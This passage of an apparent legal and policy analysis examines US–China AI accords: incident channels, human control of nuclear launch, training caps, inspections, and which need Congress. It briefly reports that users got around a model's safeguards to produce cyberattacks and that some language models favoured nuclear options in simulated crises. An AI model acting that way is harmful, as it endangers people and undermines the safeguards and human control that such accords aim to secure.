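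The first version would go beyond existing American policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not always mean that a human decides on each shot. In September, Defense Secretary (now Secretary of War) Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). Those plans would be hard to reconcile with the first version but would easily fit the third, so the third is probably closer to what the administration believes it accepted.

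China's account is compatible with all three of Bessent's versions. According to the official Chinese news agency, as reported by Global Times (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His statement was not specifically about military decisions, and he had used much the same phrase in Washington in September. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

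The evidence for this understanding is therefore weaker than for Biden's in 2024, when both governments published the same point. The new understanding covers much more, since nearly all military decisions are non-nuclear, but an American official could not show a Chinese counterpart any agreed text. If it remains oral and non-binding, the reporting rules may not require anyone to write it down.

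Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He also spoke of "joint guardrails" at a press conference, without giving details. Bessent and the Chinese news agency did not mention any progress on the incident channel in their accounts of the Shenzhen meeting.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, which had not taken place when these reports appeared. Trump and Xi are expected to meet there and discuss subjects including AI regulation, trade and Taiwan, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). The wider G20 agenda also includes AI, but NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes that part as mainly about encouraging innovation.

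### Positions in Washington

The Trump administration opposes global governance of AI but supports narrow arrangements with China. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The administration objects partly on grounds of sovereignty, since American voters cannot remove an international regulator. It also thinks that international bureaucracy would hold back American companies, and it objects to the influence that authoritarian governments would have over the rules.

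That position is consistent with an incident channel, which gives no international body authority over American companies. Bessent also separates competition from risk. He says the United States must stay ahead in AI and calls Chinese models dangerous, but he thinks the two countries can agree to keep humans involved in major military operations.

Chinese officials see the same dialogue differently. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called it an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and said that China wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing the technology. If Beijing treated the bilateral dialogue as a step towards a UN system, American objections to global governance could apply to the dialogue too.

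Trump's statements have varied. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, reports that after the summit he told reporters that China wanted to halt American progress and that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject. Two months later he talked about joint regulation, though not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He has not had to reconcile these statements because none of the accords required him to defend a text before Congress.

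Some researchers and public figures want binding limits. An open call published during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 urged governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The next month, a statement signed by AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Supporters of binding limits argue that a company or government under competitive pressure can drop a voluntary promise when it matters most. Opponents reply that China might cheat and that the United States would lose its lead.

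Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He suggests that Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead makes it easier for him to approve these talks. If so, American support for even the modest accords could weaken as China catches up.

Congress has paid more attention to AI in the American armed forces than to accords with other countries. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills, one on human responsibility for defence systems and one on preparing troops to work with AI. Frudd says they aim to preserve human accountability, judgment and skills as the military adopts AI. Congress has passed neither. The bills resemble the Shenzhen understanding in substance, but if enacted, they would bind American forces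 even if China denied having agreed to anything.

No member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill to approve the incident channel, block it or require the president to submit it as a treaty. Senators may be waiting to see whether the channel develops further, since so far it exists only as a sentence in each of two press statements.

### What the November elections change

Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections of November 2026, but this does little to change the chances of an AI treaty. A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. Republicans held 53 seats before the election, so even with all of their votes, Trump would have needed 14 from outside his party. Each seat Republicans lost raises that number by one. Before the election, either party could block a treaty alone, and nothing suggests that the results were lopsided enough to change that.

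The elections matter more for accords that need funding or an ordinary act of Congress. The majority party in each house largely decides which bills reach a vote and runs the committees that call officials to testify. A president whose party is weaker in Congress can expect harder questions about what he promised Xi, and may have to offer concessions to win votes. Some Democrats might welcome an accord on human control of military AI but still be reluctant to give Trump a diplomatic success.

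Trump does not need a vote to open the incident channel, and he remains in office until January 2029. Wu Xinbo, a scholar of international relations at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times that the election results had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

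## What could an AI accord do without a Senate vote, and what would keep it in force?

Suppose the United States and China replaced their separate statements of September 2026 with a single binding accord on AI, and that it had five clauses:

- Each government runs a channel for warning the other about serious AI incidents.
- Only a human being may decide to launch nuclear weapons.
- The armed forces follow rules of conduct when their AI systems operate near the other side's forces.
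- Private developers may not use more than an agreed amount of computation to train an AI model.
- Inspectors may visit private data centres to check that developers respect this cap.

No government has proposed this package. A president could probably carry out the clauses on the channel, nuclear launch and military conduct by giving orders to people who already work for him, as Kennedy and Nixon did. He would almost certainly need Congress for the training cap and the inspections, because they depend on private companies.

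| Clause | Who must act | Can the president order it under existing law? | Could section 33 apply? | Form that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Officials, and companies that know of incidents | Yes for officials, doubtful for companies | No | Sole executive agreement |
| Human control of nuclear launch | The president and the armed forces | Very probably | Unlikely | Sole executive agreement |
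| Military conduct rules | The armed forces | Yes, for most rules | Only if a rule amounts to a limit on weapons | Sole executive agreement |
| Training cap | Private developers | Probably not | Unlikely, unless the cap covers military models | Congressional-executive agreement, or a treaty with an implementing act |
| Data centre inspections | Owners of data centres, and inspectors | Not in general | Unlikely, unless inspectors enforce a limit on military models | The same as for the cap |

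### Promises that government staff can keep

The incident channel most closely resembles the hotline. A president can assign officials to it and order them to answer, and it does not limit weapons. Governments have extended old channels to cover new technologies. The United States and Russia began using their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for cyber incidents in 2013, according to War on the Rocks (2026), an online magazine about military strategy. In October 2016, President Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

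However, a company may learn of an incident before the government does, so a president could not keep a promise to warn China of every serious one. He could safely promise to pass on whatever the government learns.

The president could also ask developers to report incidents voluntarily. An executive order that Trump issued in June 2026 already takes this approach to testing before release. Developers may choose to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, as the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains. Large developers that already deal with the government would probably agree to report incidents, but a small company, or one that expected a lawsuit over the incident, might not.

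The clause on nuclear launch requires nothing from anyone outside government. Like the Biden–Xi statement of 2024, it would mostly commit the president to existing policy. Section 33 probably does not apply, because the clause governs who decides to launch and does not reduce the number of weapons. A senator might disagree if the clause forced the Pentagon to scrap an automated launch system, but there is no public sign that the Pentagon has one.

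A stricter version could also cover the information that reaches the president. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. It also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026. Rules about such tools would still bind only government staff, so an executive agreement would be enough. Checking compliance would be the harder problem, because neither government would want the other to examine its warning systems.

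Rules of conduct could closely follow the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Drones would keep a safe distance from the other side's ships and would not simulate attacks on them. A president can order his commanders to do this, but he would have to word the rules carefully. A rule about distances would be much safer than a requirement for human approval before any AI system fired, because that requirement could cripple some ships' missile defences and a senator could reasonably call it a militarily significant limit on armaments.

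The armed forces do depend on private companies for AI, more than the Navy depended on anyone for its manoeuvres in 1972. Earlier in 2026 the government designated Anthropic, an American AI developer, a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict how the government used its technology. But this was a dispute between a customer and a supplier. The president can carry out rules of conduct by writing them into contracts or buying from another supplier, without any new power over the companies.

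### Could the president make a developer obey?

If the president signed the training cap as a sole executive agreement and an American developer ignored it, the United States would be in breach of its promise to China. Domestic law would determine whether the president could make the developer stop, and four Supreme Court decisions bear on that question.

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the biggest obstacle to a president who wants to order developers to stop training without a statute behind him. During the Korean War, Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from interrupting production. The Court held that he had no power to do it. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion whose reasoning the Court has sometimes adopted since. He argued that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised what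 he does, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's will. A president who ordered a halt to training on his own authority would be in much the same position as Truman, because he would be citing national security to take control of private businesses.

The president's lawyers would probably rely on *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free American hostages in Tehran, President Carter had agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, although companies lost the right to pursue their cases at home. An executive agreement can therefore impose losses on private companies.

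But the Court called it "crucial" that Congress had implicitly approved of presidents settling claims by executive agreement, and Mulligan traces the practice to 1799. Presidents have no comparable history of using such agreements to stop companies from developing a technology.

In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The federal government had made agreements with Germany and other countries to handle claims on such policies differently. Mayer Brown's *Sole Executive Agreements and Their Role in US Law* (2023) quotes the Court's statement that valid executive agreements are "fit to preempt state law, just as treaties are".

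Under *Garamendi*, a state law requiring developers to publish details of an incident at once might have to give way if the accord's incident channel required the two governments to keep those details confidential. But overriding a state law is different from creating a new federal duty, so *Garamendi* would be of little help to a president who wanted to cap training where no state or federal law already did.

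In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation was not self-executing, meaning that courts could not enforce it until Congress passed a law, and that the president could not make it enforceable by order. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the cases of Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply, and Texas refused. The Supreme Court also suggested that the reasoning in *Dames & Moore* might apply only in a "narrow set of circumstances" where Congress had gone along with a practice for a very long time.

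A president who imposed a training cap by executive agreement alone would therefore probably lose in court.

### A treaty may not be enough either

Under *Medellín*, even a training cap in a treaty that 67 senators consented to might not bind developers until both houses passed an implementing act. Lower courts have said that a treaty cannot by itself spend public money or create criminal liability, and a cap would need an agency to enforce it and penalties for breaking it. Congress might also refuse to pass the act. Whether it has a duty to implement treaties has been disputed since the early years of the Constitution, and according to Mulligan no court has settled the question. If Congress did refuse, the United States would still have an obligation to China under international law to observe the cap.

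For example, the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and in October 1998 Congress passed a separate act to implement it. The act included rules for inspecting private chemical plants.

Since a training cap needs an act of Congress anyway, a congressional-executive agreement looks like the more practical form. A single act could approve the accord, set the penalties and name the enforcing agency. It would need only simple majorities in both chambers, or 60 votes in the Senate if opponents filibustered. Section 33 would allow this even if it applied, because it accepts legislation as well as treaties. Senators who consider advanced AI a weapon might still insist on a treaty, as the Senate has said it will for significant limits on armaments.

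The inspection clause raises more legal questions than the cap. The Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so an act would have to say when inspectors need a warrant. It would also have to protect trade secrets, and both concerns would grow if the inspectors were Chinese officials. Much smaller legal questions helped keep the joint early-warning center in Moscow from opening, even though it would have housed only military officers. An accord could avoid some of these problems by having American inspectors check American data centers, though China would then have to trust their reports.

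### Which existing statutes come closest?

A president who wanted to avoid a vote could look for authority in laws Congress has already passed. Three come up repeatedly: the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Defense Production Act of 1950, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict dealings with foreign interests after declaring an emergency.

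On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence before any foreign national could use two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, and reports said that users could get around its safeguards and produce cyberattacks. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier (the most capable) AI models.

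The department has a serious legal argument. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) reads the 2018 act as covering technologies with both civilian and military uses, including commercial AI. One of the department's two stated grounds was a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Just Security notes that officials have fairly regularly told chip companies by private letter that they need a licence, although it ties that power to activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction.

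Critics think the department stretched the rules. An essay for the Harvard Law Review argues that these controls apply when someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner, and that the department has said potential access is not a release. It suggests the department could instead have tried to add the models to its list of controlled items. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the episode part of an emerging system of "de facto licensing" that Congress never explicitly authorised. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but Legion, a legal technology company that lost access for its Canadian staff, sued.

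Even if the department was right, the statute is a poor basis for a training cap, because it controls what foreigners can get. A developer could train a model above the cap and sell it only to Americans. The threat of losing foreign customers might deter a company from training the model, so export controls could support a cap indirectly. But Chinese negotiators would then be relying on a law that the United States uses to keep advanced technology from China.

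They might also worry about how easily the department could reverse its decisions. The June controls lasted 18 days. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the controls had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). A president could presumably drop such controls as quickly as they were imposed.

The Defense Production Act looks more promising for getting information. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it to require developers of especially large AI models to tell the government about their training and safety tests, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). Trump rescinded the order in 2025. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argues that Biden lacked the authority for parts of the order, because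 earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises.

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) makes a similar argument against using the act to require government tests of new models. The act's main powers let a president prioritise defence orders and finance the production of critical goods. Ball and Frazier read its power to inspect companies' "books, records and properties", which might seem useful for inspecting a data centre, as a way to find weak points in supply chains that matter for war and similar emergencies. They think courts would be even less willing to accept IEEPA as the basis for reviewing American companies' models. In May 2026 they proposed voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's AI centre instead.

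Others read the same statutes more broadly. The Center for American Progress has argued that the White House could use the Defense Production Act and IEEPA to deal with problems AI creates. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the Defense Production Act and the export regulations as particularly promising for some kinds of oversight, but concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation".

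That seems right for the training cap. A president can make a respectable case for requiring reports from developers, which would help the incident channel. He would have much more trouble finding a general power to stop a company from training a model for lawful domestic use. Using IEEPA would be especially awkward, because he would have to declare an emergency about a foreign threat, and the country he would most likely name is the other party to the agreement.

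### Keeping an executive accord going

An executive accord on the channel and military conduct would have to survive both the next president and the next dispute with Beijing. Drafters can improve its chances in several ways, but few of them would help with both problems.

A permanent office is probably the best protection against neglect. The risk reduction centers were strong partly because they had routine notifications to send, so staff kept using the equipment even when relations were bad. An AI channel meant only for emergencies might sit unused for years, and nobody would notice that the right people had left. Regular test messages and reports of minor incidents would help. The office would also need technical staff and enough contact with developers that a worried engineer would know whom to call.

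Scheduled reviews let officials update definitions as the technology changes, but they are also the easiest part of an accord to cancel, as China did with the maritime talks in 2022. Drafters could put the channel and the reviews in separate documents, or state that suspending the reviews does not suspend the channel. Russia kept its promise to give notice of launches after it suspended New START, which suggests that such a separation can work.

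Notice periods give an accord only limited protection. Under a 2023 agreement between the United States and Japan on critical minerals, for example, withdrawal takes effect four months after notice, which gives advisers time to change a president's mind. But a notice period can't make a government answer the phone, and an angry government may stop answering without giving notice.

Some accords run for a short fixed term that governments keep renewing. In 1978 the executive branch sent the Senate a treaty on the maritime boundary with Cuba, but the United States had still not ratified it in 2023. Mulligan reports that the executive branch has meanwhile applied the boundary through a series of two-year executive agreements. Short terms would suit the parts of an AI accord that go out of date, such as the definition of an incident. They suit the channel less well, because either government could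 demand something in return for each renewal. Automatic renewal, which the Incidents at Sea Agreement uses, avoids most of that bargaining. Studies comparing how long agreements last do not show whether a fixed term itself makes cooperation less reliable.

Legislation offers the most protection against a later president. Mayer Brown explains that when Congress authorises or implements an agreement by statute, it can specify how the agreement may end. Congress could also create the AI incident office by statute, fund it, and require developers to report serious incidents to it, which would close the biggest gap in the channel clause. A later president could still ignore the channel or claim a right to withdraw, but could not lawfully abolish the office alone.

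The disadvantage of seeking congressional approval is that members would want something in return. Senator Henry Jackson won his condition on SALT I even though Nixon needed only simple majorities. A president who skips Congress faces different complaints. After the Biden administration signed the minerals agreement with Japan on its own authority, Republicans on two committees worried that the next administration could ignore it, and Democrats argued that the executive had no authority to make a free trade agreement alone.

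Presidents can also start with an executive agreement and convert it into a treaty later, but the precedents are discouraging. SALT II, the treaty meant to replace the SALT I Interim Agreement, never entered into force. The Cuban boundary agreements were supposed to be temporary, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement is still an executive agreement after 54 years. Once an accord is working, a president has little reason to use political influence to seek a Senate vote, especially since losing it would damage the accord. Conversion makes more sense if the governments want to add something the president cannot do alone.

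### Start informally, or hold out for a binding agreement?

War on the Rocks argues for starting with voluntary, non-binding measures. AI has civilian and military uses, so cheating on a limit would be hard to detect and governments would hesitate to reveal what their systems can do. They also do not know which military advantages AI will bring, so they are reluctant to give any up. A dialogue and an incident channel require much less of governments. If the two sides develop shared expectations about behaviour, a departure from them could also serve as an early warning.

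The article acknowledges that governments can easily abandon such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building accord. It adds that negotiators may come to value the talks for their own sake rather than for what they achieve.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November proposal. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. They argue that anyone who builds superintelligence would endanger everyone, and that neither the United States nor China would stop without strong assurance that the other had stopped too. They want the two countries to lead a coalition that would ban large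 training runs and restrict some AI research, possibly for decades.

Their draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². They estimate that developers used four or five times the proposed limit to train some models released in 2025. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. If the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, agreed to inspect a suspected site, the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

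Scher and colleagues expect different agreements to cover different parts of the proposal, much as governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the START limits separately. A president could then choose a suitable form for each part. But the proposal as a whole would still need Congress, because each country would have to pass or amend statutes "as necessary" and have an agency to police restricted research, backed by penalties. They also expect verification to need a mix of existing and new legal authorities.

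Some terms would be hard to get through Congress even if members liked the idea. The draft has no expiry date and calls for a review every three years. The Executive Council could amend it by consensus, so an American official could accept stricter limits without going back to the Senate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. In the United States, private companies own most of this hardware, and they would presumably demand compensation, which only Congress could fund.

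The power to amend the limits quickly matters because a fixed cap on computation loosens as AI developers become more efficient. The team cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if a capped agreement waited 500 days for Senate consent, as Open Skies did, developers could get about 4.5 times as much out of the same computation by the time it took effect. The cap would then be much looser than when the governments signed it. It would keep loosening afterwards, so a treaty whose numbers only the Senate could change would soon be out of date.

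The two camps agree on more of the early steps than you would expect from their goals. Scher and colleagues recommend setting up AI hotlines now, and they sketch a hypothetical path in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries then open secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of major training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after taking these steps.

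A president could issue the declaration and open the channels on his own, but domestic law would constrain him sooner than the sketch suggests. Before he could notify China of a private company's training run, he would have to learn about it, which would require either the company's cooperation or a contested reading of the Defense Production Act.

The main disagreement is about how much time there is. Starting informally does little harm if dangerous systems are decades away, but if they are a few years away, governments could spend that time building trust and still have no limits in place. A modest accord might also make leaders feel they have done enough. There is some evidence against this from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty 46 days after the hotline memorandum. But they had been negotiating about nuclear tests for years, whereas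 the United States and China have not begun to negotiate a training cap.

Congress could reduce the delay by passing the legislation first. The CLOUD Act of 2018 authorised the executive in advance to make data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments. A similar act could let the president impose a training cap on American developers once China had accepted an equivalent one, and could specify the inspections and penalties. The president could then bring the cap into force soon after signing the accord, with clear legal power over the companies. Members of Congress would have to grant that power before they knew what China would accept, and many might refuse.
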